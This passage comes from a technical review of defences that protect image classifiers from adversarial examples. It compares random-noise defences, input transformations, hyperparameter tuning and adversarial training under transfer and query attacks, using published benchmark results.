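| Resizing and padding with an extra classifier | −9.6 | 40.0% | 24.9% |
| ComDefend (learned compression) | −4.3 | 36.4% | 34.3% |
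| Feature Distillation (modified JPEG) | −21.5 | 39.4% | 39.7% |
| BaRT, four transformations | −17.7 | 44.5% | 44.3% |
| BaRT, ten transformations | −44.1 | 36.5% | 38.2% |
| Odds (statistical test) | −21.4 | 61.7% | 57.8% |
| BUZz (vote among networks), larger version | −17.1 | 89.2% | 92.6% |

Against the stronger attacker, seven of the nine defences improved on the undefended network by less than 25 percentage points, and some did worse than it. Only Odds and BUZz gained more, but they greatly reduced clean accuracy. When they refuse to classify an input, the attacker also gets no label for training the substitute model.

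BaRT with four transformations gained 18 points by this measure, but its accuracy was about 44% under both attackers. The gain appears because imitation strengthened the attack on the undefended network but not the attack on BaRT, perhaps because BaRT's random answers are poor training labels. With ten transformations, BaRT lowered accuracy more than some of the attacks did. Carlini–Wagner examples transferred poorly, so the undefended network classified 98.6% of them correctly, while BaRT classified 58.1% correctly.

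### Transfer attacks on adversarially trained networks

*RobustBlack* studies adversarial training, which *Beware the Black-Box* leaves out. Its first experiment compares an ordinary ResNet-50 with an adversarially trained one on 5,000 ImageNet pictures at 4/255. MIM changed the ordinary network's prediction for 57.8% of pictures and the adversarially trained network's for about 1.5%. For ADMIX, a later method that blends other pictures into the input while computing gradients, the figures were 77.9% and 2.5%.

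Two stronger attacks combine substitute models with queries to the target. BASES adjusts the weight of each substitute in a group according to the target's outputs, and TREMBA searches a small space of perturbations learned from substitutes. Against the adversarially trained network, BASES's success rate fell from 81.1% to 2.8% and TREMBA's from 89.6% to 3.6%. Quadrupling the attacks' computation raised TREMBA's rate only to 5.2%.

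These attackers used ordinarily trained substitutes, which are a poor match for a robust target. When the substitutes were adversarially trained too, BASES raised its success rate against a robust Swin-L, a large transformer network, from 1.3% to 12.6%. Mądry and colleagues had seen the same effect years earlier: examples built on a second robust copy were far more effective than examples built on an ordinary one. One explanation is that the gradients of two robust networks point in more similar directions than those of a robust and an ordinary network. Against an ordinary target, robust substitutes lowered success rates by 35 percentage points on average, so an attacker has to guess how the target was trained.

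Adding an ordinary network to a robust one can make the system more vulnerable to transfer attacks. A system that mixes the two had 58.5% accuracy under AutoAttack, a white-box attack, close to the Swin-L's 59.6%. Transfer attacks using MIM rarely succeeded against either, but they did so more often against the mixed system (2.0% of the time, compared with 0.6% for the Swin-L).

### Why a little noise disrupts a query attack

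A score-based attacker can estimate a gradient by comparing the scores of two nearly identical pictures:

g = u · ( f(x + μu) − f(x) ) / μ

Here f is the margin between the true class's score and the highest other score, u is a random direction and μ is a small step. The attacker repeats this for many directions, then changes the image in the way that lowers f.

Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, proposed adding fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation ν to every picture that arrives. The attacker then measures

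f(x + μu + νv₁) − f(x + νv₂)

where v₁ and v₂ are two separate draws of noise. If the network is nearly linear around x, this is about

μ · ∇f·u + ν · ∇f·(v₁ − v₂)

The first term contains the information the attacker wants and has a typical size of μ‖∇f‖. The second is pure disturbance, with a typical size of √2 · ν‖∇f‖. With μ = 0.001 and ν = 0.02 (about 5/255), the disturbance is 28 times as large as the signal.

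Local search attacks, such as Square Attack, try a random change and keep it if the margin falls. They need only the sign of the difference, but under the same assumption that sign is wrong with probability

P = (1/π) · arctan( √2 · ν/μ )

For the values above, P is 49%, almost the same as guessing. With steps ten times as large, it drops to 39%. An attack can succeed despite many wrong signs, as long as most are right. When Qin and colleagues set both μ and ν to 0.01, which makes P about 30%, a gradient-estimating attack called NES almost never failed against a VGG-16.

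They also proved an upper bound on the number of queries such an attack needs. The bound grows in proportion to (ν/μ + 0.71)², so at ν/μ = 20 it is about 860 times as high as without noise. An upper bound doesn't prove that an attacker needs more queries when the noise is stronger, though. The argument about signal and disturbance explains the effect better.

Decision-based attacks search close to the boundary between two classes, where a tiny change can alter the prediction. In *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise*, Byun, Go and Kim (2021) found that noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 changed a CIFAR-10 network's prediction for 2.1% of clean pictures, but for about a quarter of the pictures that attackers submitted during their searches. The noise therefore has little effect on ordinary users. Their method, Small Noise Defense, is the same as Random Noise Defense and takes one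 line of code.

### Noise and adversarial training under the same query limit

Qin and colleagues compared noise with adversarial training under seven query attacks, each limited to 10,000 queries per picture. Six could change each pixel value by up to 0.05, or about 13/255, while the seventh, SimBA, was limited by the perturbation's overall length. They tuned each attack's step size and let it average repeated queries. They also fine-tuned some networks on noisy pictures so that these could tolerate noise of ν = 0.05 instead of 0.02. The table shows how often four of the attacks failed.

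| Data and defence | Clean accuracy | NES | Bandit | SignHunter | Square |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, none | 96.6% | 1% | 3% | 3% | 2% |
| CIFAR-10, noise | 93.6% | 5% | 47.8% | 22.6% | 11.6% |
| CIFAR-10, fine-tuning and stronger noise | 92.4% | 51.6% | 84.1% | 40.7% | 37.8% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 89.5% | 80.7% | 62.3% | 47.6% | 49.9% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training and noise | 87.4% | 84.2% | 89.1% | 73.7% | 73.0% |
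| ImageNet, none | 74.9% | 0% | 2% | 3% | 0% |
| ImageNet, noise | 73.0% | 24.5% | 53.6% | 31.4% | 10.1% |
| ImageNet, fine-tuning and stronger noise | 71.2% | 42.1% | 60.3% | 34.8% | 14.6% |
| ImageNet, adversarial training | 61.6% | 72.4% | 41.6% | 28.9% | 15.9% |
| ImageNet, adversarial training and noise | 58.2% | 86.4% | 81.0% | 63.2% | 38.6% |

Each defence works better than the other against some attacks, but an attacker can choose whichever attack works best. On CIFAR-10, the most successful of the seven attacks failed 37.8% of the time against fine-tuning with noise and 47.6% of the time against adversarial training. On ImageNet, the figures were nearly equal, at 14.6% and 15.9%, but fine-tuning with noise lowered clean accuracy by about four points, compared with 13 for adversarial training. Every attack failed most often when the two defences were combined.

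Byun and colleagues reported a much larger advantage for noise. They ran six attacks on an ImageNet ResNet-50 with 20,000 queries per picture and limited the perturbation's overall length to 5. The attacks' average success rate was 87.9% without a defence, 10.0% with noise of 0.01 and 36.7% with adversarial training. Clean accuracy was 75.5% with noise and 57.9% with adversarial training.

Much of that advantage comes from higher accuracy on clean pictures. The attackers' success rates appear to include pictures that the defended network misclassified before any attack. Byun and colleagues counted such pictures separately in another experiment, where they made up 26% of the test pictures for the adversarially trained network and 1.6% for the noisy one. Subtracting these shares leaves success rates of roughly 11% and 8%. The adversarially trained network was also trained to resist perturbations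 of length 3, well below the attackers' limit of 5. An operator who worries only about query attacks would still prefer the noisy network, since it classifies more pictures correctly overall.

### Noise inside the network

Nguyen, Lao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks*, added the noise to a hidden layer instead of the picture. If h is that layer's output, their analysis amounts to changing the probability of a wrong sign to

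P = (1/π) · arctan( √2 · (ν/μ) · ‖∇ₕf‖ / ‖∇ₓf‖ )

The new factor is the ratio of the margin's sensitivity to changes in the layer to its sensitivity to changes in the picture. Noise misleads the attacker more in a layer where this ratio is high, but it can also change more correct answers there. The best layer is therefore one where the pictures with a high ratio also have a large margin. In a VGG-19, adding noise to deeper layers gave a better balance between misleading the attacker and preserving correct answers than adding it to the input did.

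On CIFAR-10, adding noise to the hidden layers of a VGG-19 protected it much better from Square Attack than adding noise to the picture. After 10,000 queries, accuracy was 62.8% with hidden noise and 39.8% with noise on the picture, with clean accuracy at about 93.5% in both cases. The gap was smaller on ImageNet, where Nguyen and colleagues allowed a loss of about two points of clean accuracy. Accuracy there was 22.2% with hidden noise and 17.8% with noise on the picture for a VGG-19, and 41.5% and 39.8% for a ResNet-50. Noise on the picture worked better against SignFlip, a decision-based attack, with 86.0% accuracy for the CIFAR-10 VGG-19 compared with 76.5% for hidden noise.

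Another defence in these tests, Adversarial Attack on Attackers, adjusts the scores that the model returns to mislead attackers, but leaves the top class unchanged. It therefore has no effect on attackers who look only at the top class. Under SignFlip, an attack of this kind, the VGG-19 had 5.7% accuracy with this defence and 6.4% with no defence.

Nguyen and colleagues also compared hidden noise with adversarial training on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-20, allowing the attacker 1,000 queries per image. Hidden noise gave higher accuracy under Square Attack (37.6% against 32.5%) and SignHunter (41.7% against 31.7%), but adversarial training gave higher accuracy under NES (67.6% against 44.1%). The low query limit favours hidden noise, because an attacker needs many queries to average the noise out.

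### What averaging costs the attacker

An attacker who suspects noise can send each picture M times and average the answers, which shrinks the disturbance by a factor of √M. Reducing it to the size of the signal takes

M = 2 · (ν/μ)²

repeats. With ν = 0.02 and μ = 0.001, that is 800 repeats for every direction tried. With μ = 0.01 it is only eight, so taking larger steps saves far more queries than patience does. Steps can also be too large, because the estimate becomes less accurate as μ grows. On ImageNet, Qin and colleagues found that raising μ from 0.01 to 0.05 increased NES's failure rate from 5.1% to 22.8%.

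They concluded that averaging helps the attacker only to a limited extent, but their tests support this for NES and not for Square Attack. With ν = 0.02, μ = 0.001 and a fixed total of 10,000 queries, ten repeats lowered NES's failure rate on CIFAR-10 from 48.4% to 44.3% and slightly raised it on ImageNet. Within the same number of queries, ten repeats cut Square Attack's failure rate from 30.1% to 12.1% on CIFAR-10 and from 35.3% to 17.1% on ImageNet.

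Nguyen and colleagues report worse results for the defender. Their VGG-19 with noise added to its hidden layers had 58.4% accuracy after 10,000 queries of the ordinary Square Attack, but 23.1% when the attacker used the same number of queries to submit each picture ten times. With noise added to the picture instead, repeating the queries lowered accuracy from 27.1% to 3.2%.

Decision-based attacks need a larger query limit before averaging helps them. Byun and colleagues ran HopSkipJump, which estimates the direction of the class boundary from top labels alone, against a CIFAR-10 network with noise of 0.01. At 10,000 queries, averaging five repeats lowered the attack's success rate from 22.7% to 18.2%. At 200,000 queries, averaging 20 repeats raised it from 31.0% to 46.6%. An operator who keeps records of past queries might notice so many near-identical pictures.

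Byun and colleagues also argue that averaging is unreliable in principle, because a network's average output under noise differs from its output without noise. For the function F(x) = x·x, the average at zero is dσ² instead of 0, where d is the number of pixel values and σ is the standard deviation of the noise. For an ImageNet picture and σ = 0.01, that is about 15. But the noise adds the same amount at every x, so it cancels when the attacker compares two pictures. More generally, the attacker has to fool the noisy system that the operator runs, so the attacker needs to know its average output.

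A fixed transformation, such as JPEG compression, always produces the same output for a given image, so an attacker doesn't need to average over repeated queries. *Preprocessors Matter!*, a 2023 paper by Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini, examined query attacks on systems with such a step. According to *RobustBlack*, they found that attacks that didn't account for the step were seven times less effective, but attacks designed for it overcame it easily.

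### Combining a substitute with queries

Adding noise to the input image isn't designed to stop transfer attacks. The attacker needs no feedback from the target model to make a transferred example, and noise that doesn't change most clean predictions usually won't change the wrong prediction on that example either. Attackers can also use a substitute model to rely less on the target's noisy answers. The Subspace attack uses gradients from substitute networks to find promising directions, then queries the target to choose among them.

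Byun and colleagues ran it on ImageNet with 20,000 queries per picture. The table leaves out pictures that a network misclassified before the attack.

| Defence | Success of the Subspace attack |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Random resizing and padding | 69.2% |
| Noise of 0.01 | 59.6% |
| Adversarial training | 55.6% |
| Adversarial training and noise of 0.01 | 16.4% |

Noise held six pure query attacks to an average success rate of 10.0%, but a hybrid attack, which also used gradients from substitute models, succeeded more than half the time. Adversarial training also did poorly against this attack in the test by Byun and colleagues, though *RobustBlack* reports success rates below 4% for two other hybrid attacks on an adversarially trained ResNet-50. The test by Byun and colleagues was harder for adversarial training because their network had trained against perturbations of limited overall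 length, while the attack limited the change to each pixel. Combining noise with adversarial training worked much better than using either alone, probably because adversarial training made the substitutes' gradients a poor guide while noise made the queries unreliable.

### An attacker who obtains the parameters

A white-box attacker can compute the gradient by backpropagation instead of inferring it from small differences between scores. This gives the gradient at the noisy picture, which is close to the gradient at the original when the noise is small. The noise that hides these differences from a query attacker therefore barely affects PGD. Byun and colleagues acknowledge that their noise is too weak to prevent white-box attacks. The white-box attack by Gao and colleagues often succeeded even against noise 50 times as strong.

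Black-box tests also overstate the robustness of adversarially trained networks, but these networks keep much of their robustness when the attacker has the parameters. In *RobustBlack*, the most successful black-box attack on the robust ResNet-50 at 4/255 was Square Attack with 1,000 queries, which changed 16.1% of predictions. AutoAttack, with full access to the network, succeeded 43.8% of the time.

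## How are the settings chosen, and how much does tuning achieve?

Every defence described so far has settings, such as the standard deviation of added noise or the JPEG compression quality. Developers chose some by convention or to speed up training, and others by trying many values and keeping the best. Trying many values can improve a defence, but it can also select values at which a particular attack happens to fail.

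### Two settings chosen without regard to attacks

RobustNorm divides each channel by its range raised to a power p. Awais and colleagues chose p = 0.2 because training converged fastest with it and it worked on several datasets. They later found that other powers gave a ResNet-20 higher accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10. For example, p = 0.05 did better than 0.2 with a stored mean. They lacked the computing power to tune p on ImageNet.

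RobustNorm may therefore be able to outperform its published results. But at p = 0.05 the layer hardly normalises, since it divides a channel with a range of 8 by only 1.11. The gain may come from weaker normalisation, which would fit the finding that networks without batch normalisation are harder to attack. It may also come from the attack more often missing adversarial examples that exist, since PGD and Carlini–Wagner already gave very different results for a RobustNorm network with p = 0.2. Choosing p for fast training at least avoids selecting values that cause such misses.

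The constant k controls how much the Stein layer adds to each variance. Ivolgina and colleagues followed a 1986 statistics paper and chose values of k at the edge of the permitted interval. Moderate changes to k made little difference in their experiments, which is unsurprising because even the largest permitted k barely changes a typical variance in layers of realistic size.

### Noise, cropping and compression

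The strength of an input transformation matters much more. In *Closing the Gap*, Zimmer, Andreina and colleagues (2023) published unusually detailed results for three transformations: random noise, random cropping and JPEG compression. They used each one to defend a CIFAR-10 network, then attacked the network with up to 20,000 queries per picture. Against noise and cropping they used PopSkipJump, an attack built for classifiers that give random answers. Against JPEG compression they used SurFree, which needs consistent answers. Both attacks used only the top label and could make perturbations of length up to 3.

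| Defence | Setting | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise (standard deviation) | None | 95% | 47% |
| | 0.02 | 94% | 53% |
| | 0.05 | 82% | 71% |
| | 0.07 | 65% | 60% |
| | 0.10 | 36% | 33% |
| Cropping (width kept, of 32 pixels) | None | 95% | 41% |
| | 29 | 91% | 37% |
| | 25 | 83% | 33% |
| | 22 | 67% | 49% |
| | 18 | 38% | 41% |
| JPEG (quality) | None | 95% | 21% |
| | 85 | 92% | 73% |
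| | 60 | 87% | 60% |
| | 35 | 80% | 63% |
| | 10 | 48% | 50% |

More noise raises robust accuracy up to a standard deviation of 0.05 and then lowers it. At 0.10, clean and robust accuracy are almost equal, because the noise itself causes most of the errors. Cropping greatly reduces clean accuracy for little or no benefit. With JPEG compression, a quality of 85 gave the best clean and robust accuracy. This was the mildest setting that Zimmer and colleagues tried, so an even milder one might do better.

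BaRT's random transformations can also be too strong. In *Beware the Black-Box*, raising the number of transformations from four to ten lowered both clean accuracy and accuracy under the stronger transfer attack.

Small differences in the table mean little, because each robust accuracy comes from only 100 images. If the true value is 50%, the standard error is five percentage points. The two "None" rows for noise and cropping describe the same undefended network under the same attack, yet they differ by six points. On ImageNet, PopSkipJump left even the undefended network with 97% accuracy, so those results cannot be used to rank the defences.

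Fine-tuning a network on noisy images lets it tolerate stronger noise and can also give some protection by itself. Qin and colleagues tested their fine-tuned CIFAR-10 network with and without added noise at test time. Square Attack failed 37.8% of the time with noise and 6.1% without it, so the noise provided most of the protection. NES failed 51.6% of the time with noise and 40.7% without it, so most of the protection against that attack came from fine-tuning.

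### Switching on a defence only when the network is unsure

To preserve clean accuracy, Zimmer and colleagues proposed applying noise, cropping or compression only to pictures that the network classifies with low confidence, meaning that its highest class probability is below a threshold τ:

- if the highest probability is below τ, classify the picture with the defence on
- otherwise, classify it with the defence off

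The idea relies on how decision-based attacks search. The attacker starts with an image from another class, or a heavily distorted one, and uses binary search to find the blend with the original at which the predicted label changes. The two leading classes have equal probabilities at that point, so neither can exceed ½. The attacker then explores the area around this boundary, so the classifier's confidence is low for many of the queries.

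Zimmer and colleagues first adjusted the networks' probabilities to match how often their predictions were right. After this adjustment, 90% of the ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures that were classified correctly had a confidence above 0.9. On CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, 80% had a confidence above 0.5.

The next table shows CIFAR-10 results for noise of 0.05 and for JPEG compression at quality 85. Each cell lists clean accuracy, then robust accuracy.

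| Threshold τ | Noise | JPEG |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (never on) | 95%, 47% | 95%, 21% |
| 0.5 | 95%, 44% | 95%, 52% |
| 0.6 | 94%, 49% | 95%, 36% |
| 0.8 | 94%, 59% | 94%, 67% |
| 0.97 | 87%, 64% | 92%, 83% |
| 0.99 | 83%, 71% | 92%, 65% |
| 1 (always on) | 82%, 71% | 92%, 73% |

With noise, a threshold of 0.8 recovers 12 points of clean accuracy and loses 12 points of robust accuracy. Always adding weaker noise, of 0.02, gives the same clean accuracy and 53% robust accuracy. The threshold therefore gains about six points of robust accuracy, a difference that could be due to chance. A threshold of 0.5 gave no protection with this noise, although the argument about equal probabilities suggests it should. The attacker must cross the low-confidence region, as that argument proves, but disturbing the search there doesn't necessarily stop the attack.

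Zimmer and colleagues report larger gains. In their tests, the threshold raised robust accuracy under PopSkipJump by up to 9 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 20 on CIFAR-100, while lowering clean accuracy by at most two points. Under SurFree on CIFAR-10, it raised robust accuracy by up to 34 points without lowering clean accuracy. They also compared their method with an adversarially trained network at a clean accuracy of about 91%. Under PopSkipJump, robust accuracy was 43% for cropping with a threshold and 83% for adversarial training. Under SurFree, it was 84% for JPEG compression with a threshold and 76% for adversarial training.

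The SurFree results are too erratic to support that last comparison. The 84% comes from a threshold of 0.97 and a JPEG quality of 75, while thresholds of 0.9 and 0.99 gave 61% and 71%. On CIFAR-100 with a quality of 85, robust accuracy was 90% at a threshold of 0.7, 51% at 0.8 and 94% at 0.9. Clean accuracy fell by only one point at each step, so the defence hardly changed. Sampling error is too small to explain these differences, so the SurFree attack probably got stuck in some runs. Choosing the setting with the highest robust accuracy is therefore likely to select a run in which the attack failed.

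The threshold also means that the defence never switches on if an attacker builds a picture on a substitute network and the target misclassifies it with high confidence. An attacker who can see the class probabilities could try to keep the target's confidence above the threshold during the search. Zimmer and colleagues acknowledge that their method is suited to defending against attackers who see only the top label.

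### Learning rates and smoothness

The settings for ordinary training can also affect robustness, even without an added defence. Zimmer and Karame varied the learning rate, weight decay, momentum and batch size of networks trained on clean pictures. They expected these settings to affect robustness by changing a network's smoothness, which is how slowly the gradient of its loss changes between nearby pictures. A network is less smooth when κ, the largest curvature of its loss with respect to the pixels, is high.

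A high learning rate favours smooth solutions because training can't settle where the loss curves sharply. Suppose that the loss near a minimum is ½hw², where w is a single weight's distance from the minimum and h is the curvature. One step of gradient descent with learning rate η changes w to

(1 − ηh) · w

If ηh is greater than 2, each step moves the weight further from the minimum, so training leaves that minimum. Training can therefore settle only where the curvature h is below 20 when the learning rate η is 0.1, or below 2,000 when η is 0.001. Here h is curvature with respect to the weights, which earlier research links to curvature with respect to the pixels. Zimmer and Karame confirmed the link on 100 CIFAR-10 images, where networks trained at lower learning rates had a higher κ.

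Smoothness should help against query attacks. If g is the gradient at a picture and the loss must rise by c before the network misclassifies it, every successful perturbation δ has a length of at least

c/‖g‖ − 2κc²/‖g‖³

With c = 1 and ‖g‖ = 2, this minimum falls from 0.4 to 0.2 as κ rises from 0.4 to 1.2, so the attacker may succeed with a smaller change when the network is less smooth.

Transfer attacks should behave in the opposite way. Substitute networks are typically smooth, and their gradients are a poor guide to a target with a more irregular loss surface. Zimmer and Karame measured the cosine similarity between the gradients of a substitute trained at η = 0.1 and those of various targets. The median was about 0.25 for targets trained at high learning rates and close to 0 for those trained at low ones.

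They also offer a proof, but it supports only part of this explanation. It bounds the probability of a successful transfer by adding one term for the substitute and one for the target, each of the form

ξ / ( ℓ − εB · (1 + √((1 + S)/2)) − κε² )

Here ξ is the network's average loss, ℓ is its lowest loss on any wrong label, B is its largest gradient and S is the highest similarity between the two networks' gradients. A lower S reduces the bound, but a higher κ raises it by making the denominator smaller, which is the opposite of what Zimmer and Karame conclude from it. The measured similarities are better evidence for their explanation than the proof is.

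### What the learning rate changed

Zimmer and Karame trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and attacked 1,000 pictures at 8/255. For the transfer attack, they used ten substitutes with different architectures, all trained with default settings. The query attack was Square Attack, limited to 500 queries per picture. For a single network, they measured these accuracies:

| Learning rate | Clean | Transfer attack | Query attack |
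|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 83% | 48% | 13% |
| 0.001 | 89% | 31% | 20% |
| 0.004 | 92% | 5% | 21% |
| 0.01 | 93% | 1% | 22% |
| 0.1 (default) | 95% | 0% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 93% | 0% | 26% |

Lowering the learning rate raised accuracy under the transfer attack from 0% to 48%, but lowered it under the query attack from 26% to 13%. The gain under the transfer attack does not seem to come only from the networks learning less. A momentum of 0.99 lowered clean accuracy to 84%, about the same as the lowest learning rate did, but that network kept only 4% accuracy under the transfer attack.

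The effect was weaker on ImageNet. Lowering the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.001 raised accuracy under the transfer attack from 11% to 20% but reduced clean accuracy from 69% to 47%.

In their abstract, Zimmer and Karame report improvements of up to 64% against transfer attacks and 28% against query attacks. Both figures match results for groups of three networks, each trained on a different third of the data, whose outputs were averaged. Splitting the data can matter more than the learning rate. At the default rate, accuracy under the transfer attack was 0% for seven networks each trained on the whole dataset and 63% for seven each trained on a different seventh. The split lowered clean accuracy from 96% to 86%.

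All these transfer results depend on substitutes trained with default settings. An attacker who knows the defence could train substitutes at a low learning rate or on parts of the data. *RobustBlack* found that transfer attacks on adversarially trained networks worked better when the substitutes had similar training, but Zimmer and Karame didn't test matched substitutes.

### A search over 100 configurations

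Since the best learning rate depends on the attack, Zimmer and Karame tuned all four settings together to find a compromise. They had two goals: high clean accuracy and high accuracy under whichever of the two attacks reduced it more. They used NSGA-II, a genetic algorithm for problems with several goals. It starts with a set of configurations, keeps those that no other configuration beats on every goal, and combines and randomly alters them to produce the next generation. They ran five generations of 20 configurations, for a total of 100.

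| Defence | Clean | Transfer attack | Query attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network, average of the earlier tests | 92% | 8% | 28% |
| One network, tuned | 87% | 51% | 30% |
| One network, JPEG compression | 85% | 35% | 30% |
| Seven networks, same data, tuned | 90% | 47% | 46% |
| Five networks, separate data, tuned | 87% | 62% | 44% |
| Adversarial training | 86% | 69% | 68% |

Tuning a single network made it much more accurate under the transfer attack but hardly helped under the query attack. The tuned network's accuracy under the query attack was 30%, while Zimmer and Karame measured 26%, 28%, 29% and 34% for the default configuration in four separate sweeps. Adversarial training was 18 points more accurate than the tuned network under the transfer attack and 38 points more accurate under the query attack, and its clean accuracy was only one point lower. Using several tuned networks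 narrowed the gap, but classifying a picture with five networks takes five times the computation.

The winning configuration for a single network combined a learning rate of 0.13 with a weight decay of 0.00002 (default 0.0005) and a batch size of 1,024 (default 128). Although the learning rate isn't low, the configuration still fits the smoothness argument. Earlier research found that curvature tends to fall as the ratio of learning rate to batch size rises, and here that ratio is about a sixth of its default. The product of learning rate and weight decay, which also affects smoothness, is about one eighteenth of its default.

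Tuned training took 41 epochs on average, compared with 186 at the default settings, while adversarial training can take up to 40 hours on a graphics processor. This comparison excludes the search for the tuned settings. Even if each configuration takes only 41 epochs, testing 100 of them requires as much training as 22 default runs. Developers can skip that search only if they can reuse the settings for other networks and datasets.

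The figures are also weak evidence of how the tuned network would do against stronger attackers. Square Attack was allowed only 500 queries, so it may run out before it succeeds. When Qin and colleagues allowed 10,000 queries and a larger perturbation, it failed on only 2% of pictures against an undefended CIFAR-10 network. Zimmer and Karame didn't test any white-box attacks. A white-box attacker can run Square Attack too, so the tuned network's accuracy under the strongest white-box attack can't exceed about 30%. It is probably far lower, since PGD usually reduces the accuracy of ordinarily trained networks to almost zero at 8/255.

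### How a search can reward a weak attack

An automated search keeps the settings with the highest measured robust accuracy. That figure includes both pictures that have no adversarial example and pictures that have one the attack failed to find. The search can't distinguish the two, so it also favours settings that only make adversarial examples harder for the attack to find.

If a developer measures robustness using PGD with cross-entropy, tuning could include a constant that multiplies the network's output scores. A large constant can make PGD fail without changing any classification, so tuning would select the largest one available. Measured robustness would improve greatly, although every adversarial example would still work. Real settings, such as the amount of randomness, can have the same effect less obviously.

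The danger grows with the number of settings. Sitawarin and colleagues had to tune as many as 33 transformations for their improved version of BaRT, and they used Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the settings already tried and uses it to choose promising ones to try next. It suits problems like this one, where each trial takes a lot of computation because it involves training a network and attacking it. On Imagenette, the tuned defence did well under a standard attack but very badly under their stronger one. A developer who had tested only with the standard attack would have considered the search a success.

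Chance can also inflate the best score. Zimmer and colleagues tried 11 thresholds at each of six noise levels, for 66 combinations. If every combination had a true robust accuracy of 50% and was tested on its own set of 100 images, the best would typically score about 62%.

### A sounder way to tune

Developers can avoid much of this by training on one part of the data, comparing settings on a second, and using a third only once, after choosing all the settings. Zimmer and Karame attacked pictures from the test set and reported the best values their search found, so their tuned results are probably somewhat too high. A larger final test also reduces the margin of error, which is about ten percentage points either way with 100 pictures and three with 1,000.

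The attack inside the search should be adaptive. It should compute gradients through the whole defence, average them over fresh random draws if the defence is random, and use a loss that still works when the network is very confident. It doesn't have to be the strongest attack, because the developer may need to run it hundreds of times, but its settings need tuning for each candidate. Query attacks can partly overcome noise by taking larger steps, so keeping the step size fixed while increasing the noise makes the defence seem to improve faster than it does.

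Before accepting the winning configuration, the developer can check that the attack still works on it, for example by raising the attack's budget until accuracy reaches zero. Comparing the best of 100 configurations with a single adversarially trained network is unfair to adversarial training, although adversarial training won in Zimmer and Karame's comparison.

The final test should use a different attack from the one in the search, preferably several. If the search used PGD, the final test could add a gradient-free attack and one designed by people who didn't build the defence. AutoAttack suits a fixed network but can be too weak for a randomised defence. If robust accuracy drops sharply in the final test, the search has probably selected settings that work only against the attack it used. The developer can then add the stronger attack to the search, but will need new test images and another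 unused attack to judge the result.

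## How do these defences compare with adversarial training today, and do they add to it?

Adversarial training has improved greatly since Mądry and colleagues introduced their method in 2017. Their CIFAR-10 network has 44.0% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, while the best networks now reach about 75%.

### Current scores

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, measures networks' accuracy under AutoAttack and also lists the lower figure if a later attack reduces it further. Its newest model dates from 2024, according to *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), so more recent results appear only in papers. The table includes results from the leaderboard and from papers. The perturbation budget is 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet.

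| Data | Adversarially trained network | Additional images | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ViT-L/2 (2025) | Synthetic | 95.8% | 75.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet-94-16 (2024) | 300 million synthetic | 93.7% | 73.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | ViT-B/2 (2026) | Synthetic | 95.1% | 72.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | PreActResNet-18 (2021) | 100 million synthetic | 87.4% | 58.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet-34-20 (2024) | None | 86.1% | 58.1% |
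| CIFAR-10 | PreActResNet-18, single-step training (2020) | None | 83.3% | 43.2% |
| ImageNet | Swin-L | – | 78.6% | 59.7% |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 (2020) | – | 64.0% | 35.0% |

The top result comes from *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, by Wu, Song and colleagues. Vision transformers (ViTs) cut a picture into patches and learn which patches to relate to each other. The 2026 result comes from *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, which raised the same ViT-B/2 network from 71.3% to 72.0% by using a diffusion model's internal features as an extra training signal.

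Most of the recent progress on CIFAR-10 depends on training images generated by diffusion models. Wu, Song and colleagues trained a ViT-B/2 on different mixtures of real and generated images and tested it with 40-step PGD. With only real images, clean accuracy was 77.2% and robust accuracy was 56.9%. With 90% generated images, clean accuracy rose to 94.4% and robust accuracy to 73.8%. Diffusion models have therefore improved robustness more by supplying training data than by purifying inputs.

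### What the best networks cost to train

In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) used more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations to train the WideResNet-94-16. They estimate that a training update with a ten-step attack takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. Counting passes through the network would give 11 times, but an attack step doesn't need gradients for the weights, which probably explains the lower figure.

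Their network is also large. With a depth of 94, it probably has about 365 million parameters, judging by the 267 million in the WideResNet-70-16 and the 316 million in the WideResNet-82-16. According to Wu, Song and colleagues, classifying one picture takes 38.8 billion operations with the WideResNet-70-16 and 21.9 billion with the ViT-B/2. Adversarial training doesn't increase the time a given network needs to classify a picture, but the highest scores require slow networks.

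The ViT-L/2 trained for 10,000 epochs in batches of 1,024 images, at 3.18 updates per second on a TPU v4-256, a large cluster of Google's AI chips. If an epoch covers 50,000 images, as is usual for CIFAR-10, training took about 488,000 updates and 43 hours. The ViT-B/2 reached 71.3% in less than three hours on the same hardware, so the last few percentage points took by far the most training time.

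Bartoldson and colleagues fitted a formula to many training runs to predict how far this can go:

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

L is the loss under attack, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training pictures. The other symbols are fitted constants, but B and E are smaller when the synthetic pictures are more realistic. A larger network and more data shrink the first two terms towards zero, but E remains. With perfectly realistic pictures, the predicted robust accuracy levels off at about 90%.

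In a small study, people also classified only about 90% of the attacked pictures correctly. AutoAttack had altered the rest so much that the original label no longer fitted. Reaching the human level by scaling alone would take about 10³⁰ operations, roughly a billion times as many as the WideResNet-94-16 needed. Further progress will therefore depend on better methods. Bartoldson and colleagues already matched the previous best network with 20% less computation in training and 70% less when classifying.

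### Clean accuracy and unfamiliar attacks

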